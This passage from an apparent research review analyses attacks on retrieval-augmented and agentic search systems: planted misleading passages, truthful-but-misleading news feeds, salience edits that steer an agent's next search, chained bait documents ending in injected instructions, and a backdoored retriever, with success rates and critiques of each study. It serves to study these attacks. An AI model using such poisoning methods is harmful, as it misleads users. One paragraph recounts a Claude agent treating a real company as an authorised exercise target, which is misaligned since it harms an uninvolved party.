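Their tests with more planted passages suggest that the attack does not work through deduction alone. When they kept one linking passage and increased the number of passages giving the stand-in's value from one to five, success on MS-MARCO rose from 84% to 97%. The deduction requires that premise only once, so the four extra passages must have helped in some other way, by making the target answer more prominent or by pushing genuine passages out of the ten.

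The simplest way to check whether the model joins the passages would be to remove the linking passage. A sharper test would keep that passage but change it to claim that the two series have *different* numbers of episodes. If the model still answered 26, it would not be using the link. Until someone runs such a test, the 40% to 66% that the bare passages achieved is best read as an upper limit on how often the model reached the answer by joining them.

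### Five documents that each hint at the answer

Pereira and colleagues start from a wrong answer, as other attackers do, but try to avoid having any one document argue for it strongly. A small Llama 3 model writes five paragraphs per question in a neutral reference style. About four fifths of each paragraph is ordinary background, and the misleading part runs to between 19 and 29 words. That part takes a different form in each document:

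- a choice of details that makes the wrong answer seem plausible
- a link between the question and ideas associated with the wrong answer
- wording that blurs the difference between the right answer and the wrong one
- an assumption, made in passing, that the wrong answer is correct
- a brief but fairly open statement in support of it

None of the five mentions the correct answer.

They tested this on 100 matched pairs of questions from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. They varied the retriever (based on weighted word counts, embeddings, or connections between documents), the number of passages retrieved (two, three or five) and the generator (Llama 4 Scout or gpt-oss-120b). They also compared a single poisoned database with a pair of databases holding the same documents, where the attacker had poisoned one or both. Together these choices make 108 configurations.

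Pereira and colleagues conclude that the attack can succeed about as often as direct poisoning while leaving a weaker trace in each document. They base the second claim on their own visibility score, which rated most of the planted text as normal and flagged far more of the text from a direct attack. The score depends heavily on the share of a document's sentences that look poisoned, so a paragraph that is four fifths background will tend to score low even if its one misleading sentence is blatant. A low score is therefore not good evidence that a careful reader would find the document harmless.

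For the direct attack, they used results from an earlier study by the same group, *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026). For each question, the group had generated an adversarial passage that stated the false answer in its first sentence, and tested it in 432 configurations. Both studies used regression to estimate each design choice's average effect on the attack success rate, holding the others fixed.

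| Change to the system or attack | Direct poisoning, change in ASR (points) | Micro-Collaborative Poisoning, change in ASR (points) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | +16.9 | +8.8 |
| Graph-based retriever instead of word counts | −14.3 | −6.4 |
| A second database added | −4.4 | −8.4 |
| Two databases poisoned instead of one | +6.2 | +11.0 |
| Five passages retrieved instead of two | Less than 4.4 either way | +7.6 |

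The direct attack depended more on the choice of retriever and generator, while the distributed attack depended more on retrieval depth and the number of poisoned databases. Still, poisoning several databases seems to matter less than Pereira and colleagues claim when they call it the central driver of their attack. Adding a clean copy of the database cut attack success by 8.4 points, and poisoning that copy as well raised it by 11.0. Attack success was therefore only 2.6 points higher with two poisoned databases than with one. Most of the 11.0-point increase came from removing the protection that the clean copy had provided.

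### Deduction or accumulated suggestion

The design of Micro-Collaborative Poisoning doesn't require the model to deduce anything. The five documents all support the same conclusion, and none supplies a premise that another lacks. The document that links the question to related ideas slightly resembles InceptionRAG's linking passage, but it isn't a step in a fixed chain. If the documents do work together, it's more likely that each makes the same answer seem slightly more probable.

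Models can give the same text more weight when it is split into several records. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave models four 40-word extracts from one document, either as one record or as four, with the same words in the same order. They measured the share of probability that each model assigned to the answer the extracts supported, compared with the opposite answer. Using four records instead of one raised that share by 10.3 to 32.7 points across four models of up to eight billion parameters and two sets of contested questions.

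Liu and colleagues also measured the effect of lengthening a single record from 40 words to 160. In seven of the eight combinations of model and question set, this had less effect than splitting the same 160 words into four records. The direction of the result held when they fixed the number of slots and the length of the prompt, so longer prompts or extra headings alone cannot explain it. Splitting added no premise, so deduction cannot explain the gain either. The models apparently gave more weight to what looked like more pieces of evidence.

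Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found a related effect when two sources disagreed about a fictional person, company or building. The 13 open-weight models they tested generally chose the claim from a government agency or newspaper over one from a private individual or social media account, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that choice. The models only had to choose between two stated values, not infer an answer. However, Liu and colleagues cite work by Ross and colleagues in which duplicates and paraphrases did little to improve correct answers, while varied documents helped a great deal. If that holds for false answers too, the variety of the five hints used by Pereira and colleagues may matter more than their number.

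These experiments make accumulation a plausible explanation for Micro-Collaborative Poisoning, but Pereira and colleagues' measurements don't establish it. Their main retrieval measure records whether *at least one* poisoned document reached the model, not how many did. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised that chance by 14.1 points, which alone might account for the 7.6-point rise in success. The comparison with direct poisoning has a similar weakness, because an attacker who plants five documents can fill more of the extra places in a longer list than one who plants a single document, however strong each document is. A fairer comparison would plant five direct-poisoning passages.

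Removing the documents one at a time would help show whether the attack works through deduction, accumulated suggestion or a single strong document, most likely the one that openly states support. A deduction should fail if either premise is removed, whereas accumulated suggestion should weaken gradually as hints are removed. If one explicit document is mainly responsible, removing it will prevent most successful attacks, and removing any other will change little.

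Planted passages can also reinforce each other when one of them weakens the genuine evidence, which involves neither deduction nor repetition. In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen and colleagues use a passage that raises a limitation in the grounds for the correct answer, without naming that answer, and then presents the target answer as the result of a later or independent check. This passage matters most when genuine evidence also reaches the model, because it gives the model a reason to discount that evidence. Like the attack's other passages, it has to work alone, so it supplies no missing premise. Chen and colleagues fixed all the passages in advance, with no feedback from the system under attack, and still matched or outperformed earlier attacks in most of the settings they tried.

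## Arranging true statements so that they suggest a false conclusion

In Dahal and Xiong's Boeing example, the statements about the company's Seattle facilities and the city's drug trade could both be true, whereas *InceptionRAG* had to plant at least one false statement. If a model connects Boeing with the drug trade, the error comes from a premise the model adds, roughly that a company takes part in whatever its city is known for.

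Seattle appears in both passages, as a bridge entity would, but the two facts don't form a chain. If a factory is in Seattle and Seattle is in Washington State, then the factory is in Washington State. But a company's location doesn't link it to crimes that other people commit nearby.

The example is incomplete as an attack because the user asks which major manufacturer is based in Seattle, and the answer is still Boeing. The false link would matter only if the model included it unprompted, or if the user asked a question that the link seemed to answer.

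People also use true statements to create false impressions. *JANUS* (2026), a study of language models that give distorted accounts while keeping to the facts, cites psychological research on this practice, known as "paltering".

### A test on 50 questions

Dahal and Xiong had GPT-4o-mini write 50 test cases on subjects such as science, history and business. Each case had a multi-hop question, a correct answer, a false target answer and two sets of three short documents. The genuine set formed a chain that led to the correct answer. In the misleading set, one document introduced the subject of the question without giving the correct answer, another described the target answer separately, and a third covered something the two had in common. Dahal and Xiong told Llama-3-8B to answer only from the documents.

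With the genuine sets, the model answered 48 of the 50 questions correctly (96%). With the misleading sets, it gave the target answer to 17 (34%, 95% confidence interval 21% to 47%) and declined to answer 18.

The 17 successes are weak evidence that the model combined information from the documents. The misleading sets left out the correct answer, so the target may often have been the only candidate answer in the text. Dahal and Xiong do not report testing the documents one at a time, and they counted any response containing the target string as a success. They class 13 of the successes as false associations between entities and four as faulty reasoning, but they based this on whether the response contained causal connectives or exceeded 50 tokens. Those criteria describe how the model wrote its answer more than how it reached it. They also describe every document as accurate but do not report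 checking what GPT-4o-mini wrote.

### Generative Montage

Two larger studies used news about real events. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, January 2026) introduced an automated attack called Generative Montage. The name comes from montage in film, where viewers read different emotions into the same neutral face depending on the shots around it. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, November 2026) reported the results again with some corrections and tested why the attack works.

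Three instances of GPT-4.1-mini prepare the posts. The first selects facts from a pool of truthful posts and drafts a narrative that makes the target claim plausible without asserting it. The second splits the narrative into short posts and orders them. The third checks the posts against the source material, rates how strongly they suggest the target claim, and sends them back for revision. The posts then appear in a simulated social-media feed under different account names.

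Hu and colleagues call the resulting error narrative overfitting: the model links truthful fragments through relations that they do not establish, and accepts the story that results. They write the condition for a successful attack as

E ⊭ h* and a(F, h*) = 1

where E is the selected evidence, F is the ordered feed made from it, and h* is the target claim. The first part means that the evidence does not establish the target, and the second that the model accepts it anyway. The January definition was stricter. It described a "global lie", in which the model finds a fabricated explanation more probable than the real one. The November definition doesn't require the target to be false.

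The test set, CoPHEME, has 1,090 rumour targets and 4,950 truthful items from six events: the Charlie Hebdo shooting, the Sydney café siege, the Ferguson protests, the Ottawa shooting, the Germanwings crash and Vladimir Putin's absence from public view in March 2015. Each model first read a feed without seeing the target, inferred the feed's main claim and gave a confidence score. Hu and colleagues then showed the model the target and asked whether the feed supported it. They ran every target five times, and their success rate is the share of runs in which the model accepted the target.

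Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65%, with Claude 3 Haiku the highest at 91.5%. The two exceptions were Qwen2.5-3B at 55.4% and Claude 4.5 Haiku, the newest model in the group, at 42.4%. None of the 14 was among the strongest models available by November 2026, so the rates may not apply to those models.

In January, Hu and colleagues concluded that stronger reasoning makes models more vulnerable, but the evidence is mixed. On the Charlie Hebdo event, telling two small models to reason step by step raised acceptance by 3.1 and 6.8 points, according to the corrected figures. Within the GPT-4.1 family, however, acceptance fell as the models got larger, from 85.5% for nano to 72.7% for mini and 65.9% for the full model.

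They also tried simpler versions of the attack on the same event:

| Procedure | Targets accepted (%) |
|---|---|
| Full procedure | 77.0 |
| Without a separate ordering step | 69.7 |
| Without review and revision | 63.5 |
| One model, one prompt | 26.8 |

How the attacker prepares the posts clearly matters, since every version drew on the same pool of facts. Their order seems to matter less than you would expect from the film analogy. No single step can account for most of the 50-point gap between the full procedure and the single prompt. Hu and colleagues point out that the versions also differed in their prompts and in the number of model calls.

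### The missing premises

In one Charlie Hebdo example, the target conclusion was that Ahmed Merabet, a police officer, was the first victim of the attack. The posts placed him outside the building near the start and later reported his death. The model accepted the conclusion and explained that the timeline suggested an early encounter. But the conclusion also required that nobody had died before him, and the posts gave no times of death for anyone else. According to Hu and colleagues, the attackers had already killed journalists inside the building. The model seems either to have mistaken the order in which the feed mentioned events for the order in which people died, or to have treated "first to confront the attackers" as "first to die".

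The Sydney target was the claim that there were 13 hostages in the café. The posts described a police cordon, people visible through the windows and a count of 13 individuals. That count would give the number of hostages only if it included every hostage and nobody else, and the posts established neither. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2016) records that the gunman held 18 people, ten customers and eight employees. The target is therefore wrong as a total, though it names no time, and a count made after some hostages had left could have been lower.

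Other targets required different additions:

| Event | Content of the posts | Target | Premise the model had to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | Police released footage, and coverage turned to Michael Brown's character | Police were running a smear campaign | They released the footage in order to damage his reputation |
| Germanwings | The aircraft lost radar contact, and a timestamp showed 9:39 UTC | It disappeared from radar at 9:39 | The timestamp marked the loss of contact |

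Models can also make this kind of mistake about identity without an attacker. Hu and colleagues cite an incident that Anthropic described in September 2026. A Claude agent concluded that a real company was part of an authorised security exercise because its name resembled the fictional target's and its systems were reachable from the exercise network. Neither fact showed that the company had agreed to take part.

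### Voting and a second opinion

Hu and colleagues then tested whether a further stage of review would catch the errors. Under majority voting, the system accepted a target if at least three of the five runs accepted it. It still accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of targets across the four model families, compared with averages of about 65% to 77% for single runs.

Voting helps when voters make independent mistakes and are usually right. These five voters were runs of one model reading the same feed, and they were usually wrong by the study's standard. If every run had an independent 70% chance of accepting a target, a majority would accept it 84% of the time, so voting would increase errors. The observed rates are lower than that, which suggests that a model accepts some targets and rejects others in nearly every run. Merabet's case got five votes out of five, and the Sydney count got three.

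The other form of review used DeepSeek-R1-14B as a judge. It received the original feed and the five reports, including their reasoning and confidence scores, and accepted between 57.7% and 69.5% of the targets. It rejected the claim that the Ottawa gunman was a convert to Islam, which four of the five runs had accepted, but accepted both the Merabet and Sydney targets. The judge had no source outside the feed, so it could find a gap in the argument but could not look up who had died first.

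### Influence on belief and support for a claim

To find out which posts did the work, Hu and colleagues measured how far each one moved a model by itself. They took the probability p that the model would answer "true" and converted it to log-odds:

m = ln(p / (1 − p))

The "belief pull" of a post is m when the model reads only that post, minus m when it reads no posts. For example, a post that raises p from 10% to 50% has a pull of about 2.2.

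They then removed the post with the strongest pull from the full feed and compared the effect with removing another post at random. This experiment used 223 attack feeds for 37 targets and six open models of up to 14 billion parameters. On average, removing the strongest post lowered m by 2.73 more than removing a random one, which is equivalent to dividing the odds of "true" by about 15. The effect ranged from 0.08 in the smallest DeepSeek model to 7.71 in the largest Qwen model.

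Despite that average, removing the strongest post reversed a "true" verdict in only 15.5% of the feeds, compared with 4.8% for random removal. Those percentages include feeds that the model had rejected from the start. Among the feeds that a model had accepted, removing the strongest post reversed between 8% and 48% of verdicts, depending on the model. In most of these cases, the model still accepted the target from the remaining posts.

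The strongest posts had little effect when Hu and colleagues inserted them into 349 feeds of ordinary reporting on the same events. The average change in m was 0.08, with a confidence interval that included zero. For example, a post about Merabet's arrival might make a model more likely to conclude that he died first only if the rest of the feed also suggests it.

None of this shows whether the model was wrong to be influenced, because decisive genuine evidence would also influence it strongly, and removing that evidence should also lower belief. It is hard to determine what a set of real news posts establishes, so Hu and colleagues built artificial worlds in which they could check this exactly. Each world consists of entities joined by directed links of one kind, such as "came before" or "is inside". A set of fragments supports a claim about x and y if the links in those fragments form a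 path from x to y.

If one fragment establishes that A came before B, and another that B came before C, they form a path from A to C and support the claim that A came before C. If the second fragment instead establishes that C came before B, both fragments still mention B, but they leave the order of A and C open. The Boeing example has the same defect, since both of its facts link something to Seattle and neither links Seattle to anything further.

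Hu and colleagues had noticed that posts in attack feeds varied more in their pull than posts in ordinary reporting, so this variation might have served as a warning sign. It did not in the artificial worlds, where accounts whose conclusions followed from the evidence varied as much as misleading ones in one of the three models compared, and more in the other two. The three models correctly accepted at least 96% of the supported conclusions. A check on whether acceptance is justified therefore has to examine the link between the posts and the claim, which is the idea behind their Grounded Monitor. Hu and colleagues do not report how often the models accepted unsupported claims in these worlds, which would have been the clearest measure of the error.

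### How many targets, and how many were false

The headline rates were probably calculated from far fewer than 1,090 targets. CoPHEME lists 126 for the Putin event, which at five runs each would make 630 runs per model. But ten of the 14 acceptance rates for that event are multiples of 1/30, as they would be with six targets and 30 runs, and the other four fit 30 runs with a few missing. The same method gives 35 targets for Charlie Hebdo, 33 for Sydney, 40 for Ferguson, 33 for Ottawa and 11 for Germanwings. With the six for Putin, the total is 158, the same as the number of "deduplicated" targets in a smaller set that Hu and colleagues use later in the November paper.

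The larger number appears to count Twitter threads, many of which repeat the same claim. CoPHEME is based on PHEME, a collection in which journalists grouped threads into stories and labelled each story true, false or unverified. Zubiaga and colleagues list only six rumour stories for the Putin event. For all six events, the number of CoPHEME targets equals the combined number of false and unverified threads reported in *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018).

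The 1,090 targets were 402 false threads and 688 unverified ones, so 63% were not known to be false. Among the Ferguson targets, 266 of 274 were unverified. Zubiaga and colleagues define a rumour as a circulating story of questionable truth, which may turn out to be correct. CoPHEME leaves out the rumours that the journalists had confirmed, but some of the unverified ones could still be true. The January paper marks all six of its example targets as false, including the claim about a smear campaign in Ferguson, while the November paper calls the same six only rumours.

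The acceptance rate therefore measures how often a model accepts a claim that the posts are supposed not to establish. Accepting such a claim can be a mistake even when it is true. If evidence later showed that the Ferguson police had meant to damage Brown's reputation, a model that had inferred this from a change in news coverage would have been right by luck. Hu and colleagues do not give separate acceptance rates for false and unverified targets, so their results do not show how often the models accepted false claims.

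Some of the posts also come close to stating the target. In the Ottawa example, they mention reports of the gunman's conversion, and the target is that he was a convert. In the Putin example, they say that journalists had been asked to remain, and the target is that they had been told not to leave Moscow. The procedure excluded source posts that stated the target outright, and a classifier found a post that was enough by itself to establish the target in only 6.3% of 158 attack feeds. Outright statements were apparently rare, but accepting a reported rumour is a different mistake from inventing a connection.

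### From a news feed to a question-answering system

The model sees the target claim before it gives the verdict that counts, but any resulting tendency to agree can't explain most of the effect. In a separate test, Hu and colleagues showed three models the targets with no feed. The models judged 0% to 5.5% of them true when told to evaluate evidence, and 5.8% to 19.8% when told to use their general knowledge. With the attack feeds, the figures were 57.2%, 60.3% and 89.0%.

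A better comparison would use ordinary posts about the same event, since these might also make a target seem plausible. Hu and colleagues built 158 feeds of such posts, matched to the attack feeds by target and length, but used them to test their detector and do not report how many targets the models accepted after reading them.

The main test also allowed only "true" or "false" as answers. A model that found the target plausible but unproven could not say so, and some may have answered "true" for lack of a better option. The confidence scores don't resolve this, because they refer to the claim the model formed before seeing the target. When the model reported 0.92 in the Merabet case, it was rating its own summary of the feed.

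An ordinary user might ask a RAG system who died first in the Charlie Hebdo attack, without suggesting a name. The experiment's closest equivalent is the open report that each model wrote before it saw the target. Hu and colleagues describe one report that named Merabet as the first casualty, but they do not count how many reports contained the target.

Retrieval would also change the attack. The test models received the whole prepared feed in its intended order, whereas a retriever might return only some of the posts. If each of seven posts had an independent 80% chance of being retrieved, all seven would reach the model only 21% of the time. The attack might still work, because removing a random post reversed few verdicts and omitting the ordering step weakened it by only 7.3 points.

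Genuine evidence is probably a bigger obstacle. For a question about the first victim, a retriever should find passages that describe the order of events, and one of them might name the person who actually died first. Neither the 50 cases that Dahal and Xiong wrote nor the main tests of Generative Montage gave the model such a passage. A direct test would mix the misleading posts with ordinary search results, ask the question without naming the target, and let the model answer that the documents do not settle it.

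## Steering the next search through a wrong intermediate answer

In agentic RAG, an attacker who changes one intermediate answer also changes the next search, and so can influence what the model reads without planting all of it. The retrieved documents may be genuine and accurate, but they are about the wrong subject.

### How one error changes the later evidence

Zhou and colleagues divide each round of the agent's loop into a thought (the model's current reasoning), an action (usually a search query), and an observation (the retrieved text).

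In the pump example, the first search returns a page about the Tarrow pump, the model concludes that Corvane Engineering makes it, and the model then searches for Corvane's head office. Suppose the page also names a distributor, and the model mistakes it for the maker and searches for the distributor instead. The retriever finds the distributor's real address and the model reads it correctly, but the answer is wrong, and the profile that places Corvane in Leeds may never enter the context.

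Some systems cannot correct such a mistake. *GRASP* (2026) presents a system that splits a question into dependent sub-questions and gives each to its own sub-agent. Once a sub-agent commits to a wrong answer, the system cannot revise it, and every later sub-agent uses its full token budget on a chain that can no longer be correct. An agent that can revise its search plan may still fail to do so. In a case from *PRO-Step* (2026), an agent targeted the television network NBC instead of CBS in an intermediate step, ran the same futile search four times and then made up an answer.

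A simple calculation shows how errors add up. Suppose each of three hops has an independent 0.2 probability of going to the wrong entity. The chain survives only if all three go right, so it fails with probability

1 − 0.8³ = 1 − 0.512 = 0.488

An error rate of 20% per hop therefore spoils 48.8% of the answers.

Real hops are not independent, because the same model handles all of them and a vaguely worded question can make several difficult at once. With three hops and a 20% error rate at each, between 20% and 60% of chains would fail, depending on how often the errors fell on the same questions. An attacker also has no reason to treat the hops equally and will usually edit the document behind the weakest one. After a wrong intermediate answer, the later hops are different tasks, because the model looks up facts about another entity in other documents.

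The formula also counts every wrong intermediate answer as a failed question. If an agent noticed and corrected a quarter of these errors, its error rate per hop would fall from 20% to 15%, and it would fail on 38.6% of questions instead of 48.8%. Some wrong intermediate answers also don't change the final answer. If the question is which country a company's stock exchange is in, the wrong company may well trade on the same exchange.

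### Salience Induction

Zhou and colleagues introduced Salience Induction in July 2026. The attack tries to cause a wrong intermediate answer by editing a document while keeping every fact in it true. An entity's salience, or prominence in the text, depends on its position, the formatting, the tone of the sentence and how close it is to the words of the question. The attacker picks a decoy, a wrong entity of the right type that already appears in the document, and makes it more prominent than the correct one.

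The main example asks which drug reverses the active ingredient of Pradaxa, an anticoagulant. The ingredient is dabigatran, which idarucizumab reverses. The decoy is warfarin, a different anticoagulant, which vitamin K reverses. The attacker adds a true sentence that connects Pradaxa with warfarin, moves the sentence about warfarin and vitamin K to the top, and puts it in bold. The attacker puts the facts about idarucizumab in a lower block, along with the fact that vitamin K does not affect dabigatran. The model then takes warfarin as the bridge entity, searches for how to reverse it, and wrongly answers vitamin K.

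The attack uses six kinds of edit. Two move a sentence up or down, two add words of certainty or doubt, one changes the formatting, and one inserts a true linking sentence. A language model proposes one edit at a time, and automatic checks reject any that introduce a false claim or an instruction. After each accepted edit, the attacker runs the target agent to see what it searches for next. The edits could affect up to 30% of the text but affected 8.4% on average.

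To explain when the decoy wins, Zhou and colleagues give each candidate entity a score:

B = αR + βS

R is relevance, meaning how well the entity's relation to the subject matches what the question asks for. S is salience. Both run from 0 to 1, and α and β are the weights the model gives them. The model picks the entity with the highest B.

Since the attacker may not change the facts, R is supposed to stay fixed while S moves. Let ΔR be the correct entity's lead in relevance, and ΔS the decoy's lead in salience after the edits. The decoy wins if

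αΔR < βΔS

For example, take α = 1 and β = 0.5:

| | Relevance R | Salience S | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct entity, original document | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.20 |
| Decoy, original document | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| Correct entity, edited document | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.05 |
| Decoy, edited document | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.15 |

After the edits, αΔR is 0.2 and βΔS is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the model picks the decoy. The same edits would fail for a decoy with a relevance of 0.5, because αΔR would then be 0.4.

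Zhou and colleagues use this score to organise the attack, not to describe the model's internal computation. It gives two predictions that they could test. The first is that presentation alone can change the model's choice. On 50 development questions, moving sentences and changing their tone, without a linking sentence, redirected the model 19 times (38%). The second is that the attack should work less often when the decoy fits the question less well. The attack succeeded on 95.8% of questions when the decoy had the same kind of relation to the subject as the correct entity, 85.4% when the relation was of a neighbouring kind, and 68.8% when it was of a distant kind, with 48 questions in each group. These results fit the formula, but they would also fit almost any account in which models confuse similar things.

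Relevance and salience are also harder to separate than the formula suggests. The linking sentence was the most effective edit. Success fell by 25.0 points when the attacker could not use it, compared with 15.2 points without the formatting edit and 12.5 without the option to move the decoy up. A sentence connecting Pradaxa with warfarin adds content, and it arguably makes warfarin seem more relevant as well as more prominent.

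### How often the agent takes the wrong turn

The test set has 144 three-hop questions, half about finance and half about medicine, each with full Wikipedia articles as evidence. The main target was GPT-5.1 running in ReAct, an agent design that alternates between reasoning and searching. It answered all 144 questions correctly from the original articles. In the main test, Zhou and colleagues supplied the edited article whenever the agent searched for that article's subject. The agent left the correct chain on 120 questions, giving the attack a success rate of 83.3%.

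That rate counts any search for an entity outside the correct chain. The agent searched for the attacker's decoy on 75 questions (52.1%), and its final answer changed on 91 (63.2%). Attack success is usually measured as the share of questions that get the attacker's target answer. By that measure, it was probably no higher than 52.1%, since some searches for the decoy would not have led to the target answer.

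Zhou and colleagues then used an embedding retriever instead of guaranteeing delivery. The attack succeeded 68.1% of the time when the retriever returned one document per search, 75.0% with three and 81.9% with ten. The edits hardly affected ranking, and 97.1% of the edited articles stayed in the top three. However, the retriever searched only the supporting articles from the test set, and a corpus the size of Wikipedia would contain many more competing documents.

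The researchers also tested the edited articles, unchanged, on other agents. Including the original target, the tests covered five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen) and three agent designs: ReAct; Reflexion, which adds a self-review; and tool-calling, in which the model issues structured search commands. Success on the 14 other combinations ranged from 48.2% to 68.3%, so the attack transfers, though less well than the headline suggests.

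The articles' success rate against GPT-5.1 itself fell from 83.3% in ReAct to 61.7% in Reflexion, which is hard to explain. According to Zhou and colleagues, the first pass in Reflexion is identical to ReAct, and the self-review happens only if that pass has gone right, so the same articles should have worked about as often as before. Either the two set-ups differed in some other way, or the model behaved differently from run to run. If the model's behavior varied, 83.3% overestimates how reliably a finished article works, because the attacker stopped editing at the first success. The test also couldn't show whether self-review corrects an error, because the review happened only after passes that had gone right.

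Zhou and colleagues did not quite meet the requirement that every fact stay true, either. They used an automatic check with an adjustable threshold, which preserved 97% of the facts at their chosen setting. The strictest setting preserved all of them, but success fell to 61.1%.

Some of the "wrong" answers may also be defensible. One question asks for the country of the stock exchange that lists the insurer AXA. The expected answer is the United States, for the New York Stock Exchange, but the original article names both that exchange and Euronext Paris. After the edits made Paris more prominent, the model answered France, and the attack counted as a success. Such questions may be uncommon, since human checkers judged 95 of 100 sampled questions to be clear. But they would tend to fall in the group with the 95.8% success rate, where the decoy has the same relation to the subject as the correct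 entity.

### KidnapRAG

Salience Induction needs to cause only one wrong intermediate answer, and it relies on genuine documents for the later steps. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) describes an attack that also tries to control every later search.

The attacker first asks the system the question and observes its search queries, which several commercial services display. For each query, the attacker plants "bait" documents that should rank highly. These discredit the facts the system was looking for and prompt it to search for an invented subject. No genuine document covers that subject, so the next search finds the attacker's text. One or more sets of "chain-link" documents then prompt further searches, each leading to the next. The last document contains instructions for the model's output.

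KidnapRAG is partly prompt injection, because the last document carries an instruction and the earlier ones contain commands. The target was a fixed harmful phrase or, in a second experiment, a database command, and neither is a plausible answer to the question. The attack therefore shows that planted text can steer a series of searches, but not that a model will infer a false answer from the evidence it finds along the way.

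Choi and colleagues used 100 questions from each of the three multi-hop test sets. They ran two models in ReAct and two in WebThinker, an agent design for reasoning models. The table gives KidnapRAG's success rate with the harmful phrase, then the rate for the strongest of seven rival attacks.

| Success rate in %, KidnapRAG / strongest rival | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
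| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 39 / 35 | 66 / 61 | 54 / 53 |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 64 / 16 | 78 / 21 | 62 / 18 |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 51 / 4 | 57 / 18 | 46 / 8 |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 23 / 9 | 53 / 7 | 39 / 10 |

With Llama on MuSiQue, KidnapRAG succeeded on 78% of questions and PoisonedRAG on only 4%. That comparison is somewhat unfair to PoisonedRAG, whose passages are written to support a wrong answer, because the harmful phrase doesn't answer any of the questions. Prompt injection is a better comparison. With Qwen, a plain injection attack did nearly as well as KidnapRAG, and the difference could be due to chance on all three test sets. In the other nine combinations of model and test set, KidnapRAG's lead was too large to attribute to chance. KidnapRAG's lowest success rate was 23%, with DeepSeek on HotpotQA.

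The table also gives KidnapRAG's best result for each combination. Choi and colleagues tested chains with zero to four sets of chain-link documents on the same 100 questions and reported the result for the most successful length. For Llama on MuSiQue, the success rates ranged from 38% to 78% across these lengths.

The sequence seems to matter. Merging all the planted text into a single document lowered the attack's success rate from 78% to 37% for Llama on MuSiQue, and from 51% to 6% for QwQ on HotpotQA. With the final document left out, the harmful phrase never appeared, but Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA still fell from 75% to 18% because the agent was drawn into irrelevant searches.

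Hiding the agent's queries from the attacker reduces the attack's success rate in most cases. With QwQ, the rate fell from 51% to 38% on HotpotQA and from 57% to 30% on MuSiQue. With DeepSeek on HotpotQA, it stayed at 23%.

### An altered retriever

Someone who supplies the retriever can disrupt the same loop without changing the corpus. Many operators download a retriever because training one is expensive. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) altered two retrievers to rank documents differently whenever the user's question contained a trigger, which could be a common word such as "author". In their system, the retriever receives the original question with each new query, so the trigger stays active in every round.

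One version pushed useful evidence out of the results. Adding the trigger to questions from HotpotQA and TriviaQA lowered the agent's F1 score by 18.8 to 30.9 points. Without the trigger, F1 stayed within two points of its score with the original retriever, so an ordinary quality check would probably miss the change.

Another version kept returning the same irrelevant article, about Pavia Cathedral. It appeared among the top three results in every round for at least 99.8% of triggered questions. The agent responded with about one extra search round on average, but F1 still fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points. With a third version, designed to prolong the search, the agent ran up to 88% more rounds and its answers got worse.

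### Whether more searching corrects the error

More rounds could not help much in those tests, because every search went through the same corrupted ranking. With an uncorrupted retriever, a later search might find evidence that exposes an earlier mistake. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found some benefit of this kind in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. They planted web pages promoting fake brands and asked agents for product recommendations. In the two models they compared, repeated search led to fewer endorsements of them than a single search. The benefit remained among cases where both methods had returned planted pages.

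But the agents rarely checked a brand independently. Across ten models, they searched for independent evidence about a fake brand and reached a new, genuine page that way in only about 2% of the runs that encountered one. A prompt warning about poisoned content raised this to about 17%. With that prompt, agents accepted a fake brand and then checked it this way in 23 runs, and they dropped it in 17 of those. Checking seems to work fairly well when it happens, though 23 runs is a small sample.

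*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) reports a similar gap between being able to check information and actually checking it. Adding one misleading document raised the average rate of false conclusions from 0% to 54.7% across six open-source research agents. Yet models with search tools identified every item as misleading when asked to verify the same material.

Agents also have trouble recovering from their own mistakes when there is no attacker. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) added wrong answers that models had given from memory to the conversation before the models began to search. This raised the share of final answers that repeated the error from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron.

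They then tried several ways to give the agents better evidence. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of answer-bearing documents the agents found by 8.6 points, but raised accuracy by only 0.5 points (confidence interval −5.0 to 6.0). When they put an answer-bearing document at the top of the first results, the agents still opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the runs. Placing the decisive passage directly in the context worked much better, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with a neutral passage, on about 25 questions each.

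A larger experiment without search supports the same explanation. When the context already contained passages with the answer, a confident wrong answer barely reduced accuracy for three of the four models, while the fourth, Nemotron, lost 16.1 points. For most of these models, the main difficulty was therefore finding the right passage, and a wrong bridge entity makes that harder by misdirecting the search.

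Later searches can strengthen the mistake. In *NoteVQA* (2026), a test of questions about images, when an agent answered correctly without search but incorrectly with it, it had often adopted a wrong hypothesis early and then searched for support. The agent averaged 7.11 searches in these cases and 6.91 in cases where searching helped, so the number of searches did not separate good runs from bad ones. If the corpus is poisoned, asking the same question again can also retrieve more copies of the planted claim, as *Socrates-RAG* (2026) points out.

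A misreading may go unnoticed for several steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failed runs back to their origin and found that misread or badly integrated observations took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with 5 for fabricated facts. The difference is uncertain because only ten failures came from misread or badly integrated observations, but it fits the idea that errors based on real text are harder to spot.

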